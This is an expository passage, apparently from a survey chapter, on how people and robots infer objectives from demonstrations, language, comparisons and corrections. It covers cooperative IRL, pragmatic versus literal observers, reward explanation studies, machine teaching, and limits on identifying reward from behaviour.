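The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's work. The mixed choice is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert acting alone would make it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Efficient expert behaviour is therefore not always the best response, even to a robot that expects it, though it can be in other games, such as one where the most rewarding action is also the most informative.

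Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated the game on a grid with several rewarding areas. One simulated human went straight to the best spot and stayed there. Another gave up some reward to make its demonstration resemble what the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the true objective, so it visited the other rewarding areas too. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, so it was a literal observer. Across 500 random objectives, the robot did significantly better after the instructive demonstrations (p < 0.0001).

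Finding the best pair of strategies is still difficult, but it reduces to planning for a single agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. This is much easier than the general problem of planning for two agents with different information. The reduction assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan before the human learns the objective, an opportunity people and robots rarely have.

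### Simulated teachers and learners

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) replaced the agreed plan with a model of how people choose. Their human teacher follows the softmax rule, but the value of each action includes its effect on what the robot will believe and do next. The robot assumes the human chooses this way when it interprets the human's actions. The values of the human's actions depend on how the robot interprets them, and the robot's interpretation depends on those values, so the method solves for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

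In their kitchen simulation, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad, which needs spinach. The human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to change its belief. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, and switches to soup.

The researchers then ran the simulation with four recipes, comparing pragmatic robots and teaching humans with literal robots and humans who ignored what the robot was learning. At a lower temperature, the human picks the better action more consistently.

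| Temperature of the simulated human | Correct meal, ignoring the robot's beliefs | Correct meal, teaching and pragmatic reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| 0 | 71% | 100% |

The improvement from 46% to 97% is large, but it comes from changing both the teacher and the observer, and the simulated humans behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed. Fisac and colleagues also point out that the solution may not be unique. If a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, pressing blue to mean red works equally well as long as both sides expect it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but the equations don't account for this.

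Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, varied the teacher and the learner separately. Both were programs controlling simulated robot arms, with three blocks and 35 possible goals, such as stacks or pairs of neighbouring blocks. Suppose the green and red blocks start close together and the goal is to bring blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, the goal could also be to put blue next to red. If it instead moves the green block away from red and next to blue, the goal is clear.

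The teaching program learned to do this by testing itself. Whenever it reached a goal during training, it applied Bayes' theorem to its own movements to check whether it could have inferred the goal from them, and received a bonus if it could. When two goals were easy to confuse, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher trained without the bonus. The "pragmatic" learner received the same kind of bonus for its own movements.

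| Teacher | Learner | Goals identified | Goals reached | Product of the two | Product with 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 31% | 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Teaching | Literal | 50% | 63% | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The results in every column except the last are for 100 demonstrations per goal. With 1,000 per goal, most of the advantage disappeared, so these methods help most when demonstrations are scarce.

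With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. However, this learner isn't pragmatic in the sense used so far, because it doesn't reason about why the teacher chose a demonstration. Neither program has a model of the other. Training the learner to make its own behaviour easy to interpret made it better at recognising goals, whoever was demonstrating. It therefore cannot mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching.

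### When nobody is teaching

Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse for a robot to take a teaching human literally or to assume a human is teaching when they are only doing the task. They proved that the second mistake is at least as bad as the first in any game where both sides receive the same payoff.

Let T₀ be a teacher who just does the task and O₀ the literal observer, whose strategy is the best response to T₀. Let T₁ be a teacher who does at least as well as T₀ when the observer is literal, and O₁ the pragmatic observer, whose strategy is the best response to T₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

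U(T₁, O₁) ≥ U(T₁, O₀) ≥ U(T₀, O₀) ≥ U(T₀, O₁).

The proof takes three lines:

1. O₁ is the best response to T₁, so it does at least as well with T₁ as O₀ does.
2. T₁ does at least as well with O₀ as T₀ does, by definition.
3. O₀ is the best response to T₀, so it does at least as well with T₀ as O₁ does.

The teacher doesn't have to be fully rational. It only has to teach a literal observer no worse than someone who wasn't trying.

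Suppose that, in the grass example, the robot can take a shortcut across the grass after watching the person. The shortcut earns 3 points if the grass is fine to walk on and loses 1 if it is off-limits. Suppose also that a person who is teaching always walks on the grass when it is fine. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the grass is fine, so the shortcut is worth the risk. The pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is off-limits and stays on the pavement.

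| Person | Robot | Average points if the grass is fine | Points if it is off-limits | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Teaching | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Just walking | Literal | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Just walking | Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The literal robot earns the same whether or not the person is teaching, while the pragmatic robot's average falls by half if it wrongly assumes the person is teaching. The theorem doesn't imply that robots should always be literal, because in this game the pragmatic robot earns more overall if more than a third of people are teaching. The right choice depends on how often people teach and how well the robot's model describes them when they do.

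### Testing the observers on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then compared the two kinds of observer, both programs, on human demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' tile-colour experiment. In that experiment, some people crossed a grid for points, and others also showed a partner which colours were safe. Each program picked the most probable of the eight possible objectives. The pragmatic program used a planning model that Ho and colleagues had developed for people who are showing a task and had already fitted to these data.

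As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic program did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal program did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic program's assumption should have been correct when people were teaching, but even then it did slightly worse than the literal program, although that difference was not significant.

The pragmatic program did perform better when the researchers replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed its model exactly, so the problem must lie in how real people differ from the model. Some of the people asked to teach may have just been doing the task. Milli and Dragan checked which model fit each person better. The doing model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people in the doing group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the teaching group.

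They simulated a population in which 70% of people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the doing model. The pragmatic program's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal program's hardly changed. They also let each simulated person switch between the two models from move to move. When everyone mixed the two models equally, the pragmatic program was 97% accurate, but when each person had their own mixing rate, estimated from the data, its accuracy again fell to 90%. Differences between people seem to matter more than the average amount of teaching.

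This explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan acknowledge that at 90%, the pragmatic program would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also depart from the teaching model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic program more. They could not identify these departures, and they see such unknown departures as the stronger argument for literal observers.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring objectives

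Milli and Dragan found that the pragmatic program inferred people's objectives no more accurately when its model of people was a mixture of teaching and doing, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far better than either model alone. The mixture predicted better even when it was 99% one model and 1% the other. This is probably because each pure model assigns almost no probability to some moves that people make, and adding a little of the other model fixes this.

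They show with an example how a model can predict behaviour better and infer objectives worse. In terms of drivers, suppose an observer wants to tell cautious drivers from hurried ones by whether they brake, hold their speed or accelerate at a junction. The data contain three cautious drivers, of whom two brake and one holds speed, and six hurried drivers, of whom two hold speed and four accelerate. Two models agree about cautious drivers but not about hurried ones:

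| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious drivers, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Hurried drivers, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hurried drivers, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the hurried drivers' behaviour exactly and makes all the data four times as probable as model 2 does, but model 2 is better for inferring the drivers' types. The observer infers each driver's type using Bayes' theorem with equal priors. Braking and accelerating identify the type with certainty under either model, so only the three drivers who hold their speed matter. Model 1 gives each type a probability of 1/2, so its probability of getting all three right is 1/8, or 0.125. Two of the three are hurried, and model 2 gives "hurried" a probability of 2/3, so its probability is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 0.148. The paper misprints this product as 1/3 × (2/3)³, which is smaller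 than 1/8 and would contradict the claim that model 2 is better for inference.

The example depends on a mistaken prior. Two-thirds of the drivers in the data are hurried, but the observer assumes that half are. With the correct prior, model 1 also gives "hurried" a probability of two-thirds when a driver holds speed, and it infers the types better than model 2.

Even without a mistaken prior, a model of people can predict their actions much better by capturing details unrelated to their objective, such as how they steer around a corner, and still be wrong about the few choices that reveal it. Researchers who want a machine to infer objectives should therefore test its inferences directly, and not rely on how well its model predicts people's next move.

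### Where a pragmatic observer did better

Pragmatic reading has worked with human teachers in a more controlled setting. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had people teach a program the rewards on a 5-by-5 grid of good, bad and neutral tiles. In each round, the person saw the program's current estimate of the rewards and ten arrows, each showing the right direction to move from one tile. They picked the arrow they thought would help most.

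The literal learner adjusted its estimate to fit the chosen arrow. The pragmatic learner did the same, then made a second adjustment towards rewards that would explain why a helpful teacher chose that arrow over the remaining ones. Each person taught both learners the same map. On all five maps, the pragmatic learner's estimate moved significantly closer to the true rewards than the literal learner's did, and the pragmatic learner also collected more reward.

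The second adjustment alone doesn't explain the improvement. The pragmatic learner gained nothing from it when the teacher picked arrows at random, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the learner inferred too much from those choices.

Several features of this task made pragmatic reading safer than in the tile experiment. The teacher picked arrows only to teach. The learner knew the teacher's ten options, and the teacher could see what the learner currently believed. In the tile experiment, people also earned points for their own route, chose from a huge number of possible paths, and had no feedback from the observer. A pragmatic observer has to reason about the options the teacher rejected, which is much easier when it knows what they were.

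As another approach, Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach and helping people teach better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) tried training the teachers. Twenty people taught a robot arm to reach a point by rating eight of its movements with a slider. During practice, half of them also saw the ideal rating, which the researchers derived from machine teaching. Practice began with simple comparisons, such as movements of the same size from equally distant positions, and became harder.

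On the skill they had practised, the guided group's rating error fell by 83%, and the error in the robot's resulting movements fell by 89% (p = 0.013). The unguided group didn't improve significantly. On a new skill, reaching a line instead of a point, the guided group's rating error fell by 64% and the robot's movement error fell by 70%. Sun and colleagues present the 70% drop as a main finding, but it was not significant (p = 0.27).

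The reported p-values for rating error are also far too small for ten people, so the researchers probably treated each person's eight ratings as independent. The study gives reasonable evidence that people can quickly learn to give better ratings, but only weak evidence that this helps a robot learn a skill the person hasn't practised. Ratings are also simpler to correct than demonstrations, since each has a single ideal value.

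### A machine as teacher and a person as observer

Milli and Dragan's theorem is about strategies and payoffs, so it doesn't matter mathematically which side is human. Applying it to a machine that teaches a person is still an inference, because their experiment tested only human teachers and machine observers. If that inference is right, people do worst when they treat a machine's ordinary work as a lesson.

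Suppose a different delivery robot, whose mud penalty is 5, takes a two-action detour on its rounds. An exact, literal observer concludes that the penalty is 3 or 5. An observer who thinks the robot is demonstrating its penalty reasons that it would have shown a longer detour if the penalty were 5, and so concludes that it is 3. This observer will then wrongly expect the robot to drive through the next patch of mud to save four actions.

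People seem prone to this kind of over-reading, as Shafto and colleagues found when they told people that a teacher had picked lines that were actually random.

The theorem has two conditions that may fail when the observer is a person. One is that the agent and the observer receive the same payoff. A car built to serve its passenger may come close to meeting this condition, but a machine whose maker profits when people have a flattering impression of it does not.

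The other assumption is that the literal observer responds as well as possible to a teacher who is just doing the task. Milli and Dragan could assume this because their observer was a robot, and they assumed much less about the human teacher. When a robot teaches a person, the demanding assumption applies to the person. Someone who reads the robot's behaviour literally might, for example, overestimate how much it dislikes mud, and might happen to do better with a pragmatic reading that lowers the estimate. The third line of the proof would then fail.

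Most of the teaching methods in earlier sections, including SCOT and Huang and colleagues' lessons for the simulated car, plan for literal observers. The theorem suggests this is a sensible default. A well-planned lesson should help a person who takes it literally, and a pragmatic person should learn at least as much if they understand how the machine chose its examples. That condition is easy to violate. Lage and colleagues filled the spare places in some of their lessons with random demonstrations, and a pragmatic person might look for meaning in them.

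A machine's designers know when it is giving a lesson and when it is only working, so they can also have it tell the person which it is doing. This gives it an advantage over the human teachers in the tile experiment, whose intentions the observer had to guess.

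## Words, comparisons and corrections alongside demonstrations

A machine that can tell people when it is giving a lesson could also tell them its objective. The delivery robot could display "mud counts as three moves" and skip the demonstrations. Whether that works better depends on what the observer already knows and whether they have reason to believe the message.

### One sentence or two demonstrations

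The sentence is more precise than demonstrations A and B, which only narrow the penalty to between 2 and 4 and so leave some predictions open. Suppose the robot could avoid three patches in a row by taking eight extra actions. It would cross if the penalty were 2 per patch and go around if it were 4. Someone who understood the sentence would know that crossing all three is as bad as taking nine extra actions, so they would predict the detour.

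But the reader has to interpret the words as the robot's designers meant them, which includes knowing which squares count as mud, whether picking up the package counts as a move, and whether the three moves include the step onto the mud. A reader who includes that step will conclude that the extra penalty is 2, and won't know whether to expect the detour in A. Demonstrations A and B need no shared vocabulary, but the observer has to know where the robot was going and work out the route it didn't take.

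### Why a statement needs a reason to be believed

An observer can apply Bayes' theorem to a sentence as well as to a demonstration, but needs a model of how the speaker chooses its words in place of the softmax rule. Suppose the observer considers mud penalties of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely, and assumes that the robot displays the true penalty with probability q and otherwise displays one of the other two at random. After reading "mud costs three moves", the observer should give c = 3 a probability of q. If the manufacturer made every robot display that sentence regardless of its penalty, the observer would learn nothing from it. The observer has to estimate q from evidence other than the sentence, such as the manufacturer's record.

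Behaviour in a real situation is different because the wrong behaviour costs the robot reward:

| What the robot does | Loss if c = 1 | Loss if c = 3 | Loss if c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the two-action detour in A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Crosses the mud in B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Displays "mud costs three moves" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a robot with a penalty of 3 can give both demonstrations without losing reward. A and B are therefore some evidence of that penalty, even to an observer who distrusts the manufacturer, if they assume the robot usually avoids losing reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a machine built to mislead people might accept the loss. It is also weaker if the robot acts in a staged scene where its reward doesn't count.

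Combining the two kinds of evidence helps the observer identify the true penalty. Under the Boltzmann model from earlier, an observer with q = 0.6 who reads the sentence and then watches A and B gives the true penalty a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.51 from the demonstrations alone.

### When a machine states its objective

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared ways of explaining a machine's objective to people. As the number of features grew, people understood the objective less well and reported a higher mental workload. Direct information about the reward function worked well however many features it had, but giving people all or nearly all of that information was associated with more workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than every other method except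 direct information. With many features, they were also associated with less workload. For example, the delivery robot could state one penalty for "rough ground" instead of separate penalties for mud, gravel and puddles.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a doctoral thesis, describes further experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents were at work. Together, the results again suggest a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload. They also show that an abstraction has to suit the task and the user.

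Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tried to measure that trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Their program divided a grid into regions and showed people a map with a single reward value for each region. Complexity is the number of bits that knowing a square's region gives about which square it is, so two equal regions give 1 bit and eight give 3. Distortion is the average squared error from using a region's value to predict the reward of each of its squares.

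Two maps can be equally complex but differ greatly in distortion. Suppose four squares are worth −1, −0.8, 0.6 and 1. Putting the two bad squares in one region and the two good ones in another gives a distortion of 0.025. Pairing −1 with 0.6 and −0.8 with 1 gives 0.725, hardly better than the 0.748 from putting all four in one region.

The researchers analysed data from 45 people. Each person saw two maps, one of a grid where reward fell steadily with distance from the best square and one of a grid with random rewards. They ranked features by their importance to the reward, drew the best route they could, and rated their workload.

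| Correlation | Steady grid | Random grid |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and route score | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

When the researchers combined the two grids, each extra bit of complexity added about 33 points to a workload score that started at about 80. The very strong correlations with the ranking score are less impressive than they look, because people can't tell which of two squares is worth more when the map merges them. The test therefore partly measures whether people can read the map.

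The published version, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2024), gives results for another 45 people, who learned the rewards of colours. Distortion still correlated with worse rankings, but more weakly (−0.47 and −0.40). The correlations between complexity and workload were 0.24 (p = 0.06) and 0.18 (p = 0.11). Those p-values seem to come from one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.24. Distortion had no significant correlation with how well people chose routes, which the researchers attributed to maps that were harder to read.

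A machine can also explain the reward it expects from a particular choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested this on 124 people. Each person saw bars that split the agent's expected reward into its components, maps of what most influenced its decisions, both, or neither. People who saw the bars understood the agent significantly better than those who didn't. The benefit of the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

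### When people teach people with words

None of those studies compares words with a good set of demonstrations. The best comparisons come from experiments with human teachers and learners. In *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), learners played ten eight-second rounds, steering a character around a screen to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour and shape determined its value, but the learner didn't know how. After each round, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. All teachers saw the objects' values, but only some saw the colours and shapes.

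The researchers analysed 164 pairs, and 111 people who played alone:

| Condition | Average final score |
|---|---|
| Played alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw only values | 105 |
| Chat, teacher saw colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher saw colours and shapes | 98 |
| Chat, teacher saw only values | 59 |
| Played alone, without seeing the values | 59 |

When teachers couldn't see what the learner saw, chatting was no better than having no teacher. They could only write things like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher shared the learner's view, because the learner could see the colours and shapes of whatever the teacher collected. But demonstrations conveyed the rule less exactly. Learners who watched them tended to favour circles in general, while those who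 got messages from a teacher who saw the colours learned that circles of one particular colour were best.

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the complexity of the rule being taught. In their first experiment, with 208 pairs, each object was good or bad depending on its colour, shape and fill. After the teaching, learners judged all eight possible objects. They learned the rules significantly better from language than from demonstrations, and the advantage of language grew with complexity. Their regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language for the simplest rule and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one.

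In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. This severely impaired teaching by language but not by demonstration, as in 2020.

These experiments probably underestimate how well demonstrations can teach. The teachers' own scores didn't count, so they could have collected a bad object on purpose to show that it was bad, but most didn't. In the second experiment, 75% of demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the round. The learners were mostly watching someone do the task. A teacher who selected demonstrations as carefully as SCOT does might have taught the complex rules better.

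Neural networks trained to teach other neural networks show a similar pattern. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) found that demonstrations worked better in the simplest tasks, but language worked better as tasks became harder because it generalised better to new situations.

These results suggest that a robot teaching a person should use words when both have names for the features that matter. A robot that slows down because its sensors detect wheel slip may have no word for this that its passenger would understand, but it could still show the passenger which floors it slows down on.

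### Instructions and descriptions

The robot also has to choose what kind of thing to say. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this choice with a person advising a machine about which mushrooms to pick. An instruction names a mushroom to pick. A description gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2". If the machine will make H choices before it gets any more advice, the average value of a message is

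(1/H) × value for the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average value for later choices.

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 points now and 0.3 on each later choice, while a description is worth 1.5 now and 1 on each later choice. If the machine will choose only once, the instruction is better, by 2 points to 1.5. Over two choices, the description is better, averaging 1.25 points per choice to the instruction's 1.15, and over ten it averages 1.05 to 0.47. Speakers in the researchers' simulations also switched to descriptions as the horizon H grew. When the horizon was long enough, they described a feature that none of the mushrooms in front of the machine had, because it would matter most in later choices.

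The machine can also learn from what the person leaves out, but only if it has the right model of the speaker. Someone thinking only about the mushrooms in front of them may not mention green, even if green matters a lot. The researchers therefore had the machine infer H along with the person's objective, which reduced the risk of misreading such omissions.

The same reasoning suggests that a delivery robot should announce "I'm going around" to someone standing in its path, but should tell someone who will work beside it for months how heavily its objective penalizes mud.

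### Mixing comparisons and corrections with demonstrations

A teacher can also rank two routes, correct a route or stop one partway. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied how to combine these with demonstrations when a simulated expert teaches a program. If the teacher is perfectly reliable, the other kinds of feedback give half-space constraints just as demonstrations do, by ranking one route above another:

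| Feedback | Preferred route | Other route |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The one shown | Every alternative from the same start |
| Comparison | The one the teacher picks | The one it rejects |
| Correction | The improved version | The learner's attempt |
| Emergency stop | Halting partway | Carrying on |

A demonstration gives many constraints on the objective, while each other piece of feedback gives one. In a small test grid, demonstrations ruled out the most objectives at every amount of feedback from 1 to 20 pieces, and comparisons caught up only at about 15. The test counted a whole demonstrated route as one piece of feedback, the same as a choice between two routes, although a demonstration may take a person much longer to give.

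Larian and colleagues proved that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave fewer possible objectives than any other kind of feedback alone, except in special cases where the constraints coincide. A demonstration shows that the best route beats the others but never ranks two poor routes. For example, the delivery robot could rank a mud-free eleven-action route above a six-action route that starts elsewhere and crosses two patches of mud. That implies 2c + 6 ≥ 11, so c is at least 2.5, whereas demonstration A shows only that it is at least 2. No demonstration on the grid could provide this comparison, because routes between the same two squares always differ by an even number of actions.

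The robot loses nothing by wrongly ranking routes it isn't going to take, so a person needs as much reason to believe the ranking as to believe any other statement, such as "mud costs three moves".

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the objective uncertain. If a building has no gravel, nothing the robot does there can reveal its penalty for gravel. Their method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), extends SCOT by first choosing environments that together can reveal every constraint, then choosing feedback within them.

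They tested HSCOT on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, and held out 10 layouts to test the learner. A comparison program gave the same amount of feedback but chose it at random. On the simpler grids, learners taught by HSCOT had no regret on the new layouts, whichever kind of feedback it used, while learners taught at random had substantial regret. On grids with lava, HSCOT's learners had close to zero regret on the new layouts. But the appendix maps, which cover all 50 lava layouts, show an average regret of 0.188 for emergency stops, compared with zero for the other three kinds of feedback. HSCOT also needed fewer environments than random teaching, averaging 4.9 against 6.2 for demonstrations and 8.9 against 11.0 for emergency stops.

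The expert in these tests knew the true objective and never made a mistake. The results show that choosing varied environments can matter as much as choosing good examples. No people took part, so the tests could not show which kind of feedback people would find easiest to give or understand.

### A learner that states what it has understood

A teacher can choose feedback well only if it knows what the learner still needs to learn. Sanneman and Shah argued in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that people can teach a robot faster if they can see the gaps in its understanding. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni tested this with several teachers, none of whom saw what the others had taught. They taught the robot by showing it a better and a worse option.

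We can measure, in bits, how outdated a teacher's picture of the learner is. Suppose a robot starts with eight equally likely objectives, and one member of a household rules out four of them. A second member, who wasn't there, still thinks all eight remain, so their picture is outdated by log₂(8/4) = 1 bit. The second member chooses a comparison that they expect to rule out six of the eight, which would be worth 2 bits. If the first member has already ruled out four of those six, the comparison only cuts the remaining four objectives to two, which is worth 1 bit. The robot can prevent this loss by stating what it has already learned.

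The researchers compared two ways for the robot to choose its statement. It could summarise its average belief or, as described earlier, correct the teacher's picture of it. In simulations, four programs took turns as teacher. With 20 weights to learn, the reported rates imply these numbers of rounds to reach a good match with the true objective:

| How the robot learned | Rounds |
|---|---|
| It chose its own questions | 32 |
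| Teachers received no statements | 22 |
| Teachers received corrective statements | 19 |
| Teachers always knew what it believed | 16 |

Corrective statements recovered about half of what the teachers lost by not seeing each other's lessons. Summaries of the robot's average belief did not help when there were 20 or more weights.

The researchers then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns teaching with a program, whose lessons they could not see. With corrective statements, the robot ended up closer to the true objective than with no statements (p = 0.006) or with summaries (p = 0.018). The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the difference between conditions. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 62% of people would have taught better with corrective statements than with none.

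Part of this gain could have come from the program's rounds, so the researchers also measured how much regret people removed in their own rounds. People again removed more regret when the robot made corrective statements than when it made none (0.24 standard deviations, p = 0.038), but not significantly more than when it gave summaries (0.07, p = 0.48). For human teachers, the evidence that the robot should say something about its beliefs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it should model its teacher to decide what to say. Participants also taught in two conditions where the robot chose its own questions, but the paper doesn't analyse those results, so it is unclear whether people have an advantage over a robot that asks questions, as the simulated teachers did.

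## What behaviour cannot teach, and how selective showing misleads

An observer can watch a robot for years, make no mistakes, and still not know its objective. To infer the objective from behaviour, they have to assume that the robot has one, that it plans well, and that they know which features its objective depends on. They also have to trust whoever chose the examples. Even if they are right about all of this, more than one objective usually fits what they saw.

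### Different objectives, same behaviour

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction with its package. It can leave the package in a locker there for 8 points, or enter a corridor that leads to the reception desk and is too narrow to turn round in. Reaching reception is worth 10 points but happens one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it counts for 9, and the robot enters the corridor. A second robot, which gets 9 points for entering the corridor and nothing for reaching reception, would do the same. An observer can't tell the two robots apart by watching them at this junction, however often it does so.

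The second objective is a reshaped version of the first. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recount, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that optimal behaviour stays the same if the reward for every step from state s to state s′ becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potential Φ can be any number for each state, except that it must be 0 where the task ends. In the example, Φ is 10 in the corridor and 0 everywhere else. The reward for entering the corridor is then 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for reaching reception is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The added terms cancel along any route because the robot loses whatever it gained from entering a state when it leaves. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every route from there.

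Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a known policy when the agent follows a version of the softmax rule:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, E is the average over possible next states, and v is the long-run value of each state. Any choice of v gives a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. In a building with 100 squares and four moves from each, there are 400 rewards to find. The four probabilities on each square must add up to 1, so the policy fixes only 300 numbers and leaves 100 free. The agent's choices show which move is better from a given square, but not how good it is to be on that square.

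The observers in earlier sections had a much easier problem because they already knew that only a few features mattered. With only mud and actions to consider, they had to find two weights instead of 400 rewards.

The usual reply is that an observer who wants to predict behaviour doesn't need the true objective, only one that leads to the same predictions. Skalse and colleagues make this exact. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the observer sees under objective R, and g(R) whatever they want to predict. What they see is enough if, for every pair of objectives,

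f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The two robots meet this condition as long as the observer only wants to predict what they will do at the same junction. A change in the robots or the building can break it:

| Situation | 10 points for reaching reception | 9 points for entering the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| As before, γ = 0.9 | Corridor (9 against 8) | Corridor (9 against 8) |
| Less patient robot, γ = 0.5 | Locker (5 against 8) | Corridor (9 against 8) |
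| Far end of the corridor blocked, γ = 0.9 | Locker (0 against 8) | Corridor (9 against 8) |

The full shaping formula would give the right prediction even for the blocked corridor, because it also subtracts 1 point for every step the second robot spends stuck inside. But nobody could have learned about that penalty while the corridor was open because, as Skalse and colleagues note, the reward for an impossible move can be anything.

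Cao and colleagues compare this to a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. A model fitted to people's behaviour under one economic policy may predict badly once the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one.

The same changes can help an observer learn. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, from two softmax agents that share it but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two such agents are enough. A deadline can also be enough on its own, because an agent's behaviour changes as time runs out. For this to work, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the agent must be able to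 reach every state and have enough different ways of spending its time.

A robot could therefore teach more by showing what it does with the corridor open and then with it blocked. However, these theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy in each environment. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

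### A strange objective or a bad planner

A passenger who sees a driver miss an exit can conclude that the driver didn't want to leave the motorway or made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this ambiguity for a machine inferring what a human wants. They describe a person as an objective R and a planner p, which turns the objective into behaviour. The machine sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any objective, some planner would produce that behaviour from that objective.

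The delivery robot's behaviour has the same ambiguity. All of these explanations fit everything it does:

| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| Avoid mud and extra actions | Chooses the best route |
| Seek out mud and extra actions | Chooses the worst route |
| None | Follows a fixed set of moves |
| One point for each move that the robot in fact makes | Takes the largest immediate reward |

Watching the robot in more buildings may not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever it does there. A machine that acts on its best guess about a person's objective could therefore do very badly. For any course of action it picks, there is an objective under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

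Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the objective. Reversing both adds very little code, so the explanation in the second row is about as simple as the one in the first. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible account of a person has to be longer, they argue, because it must also specify the person's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate. They don't prove this last step, and all of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language.

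They answer that the observer needs some assumptions about what counts as sensible planning or a likely objective, which can't come from the behaviour alone. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Assuming that the delivery robot is at least a competent planner is enough to reject the idea that it loves mud. Engineers can test this assumption on a robot, though not on a person, by giving its planner a known objective, such as reaching a marked square, and checking the route.

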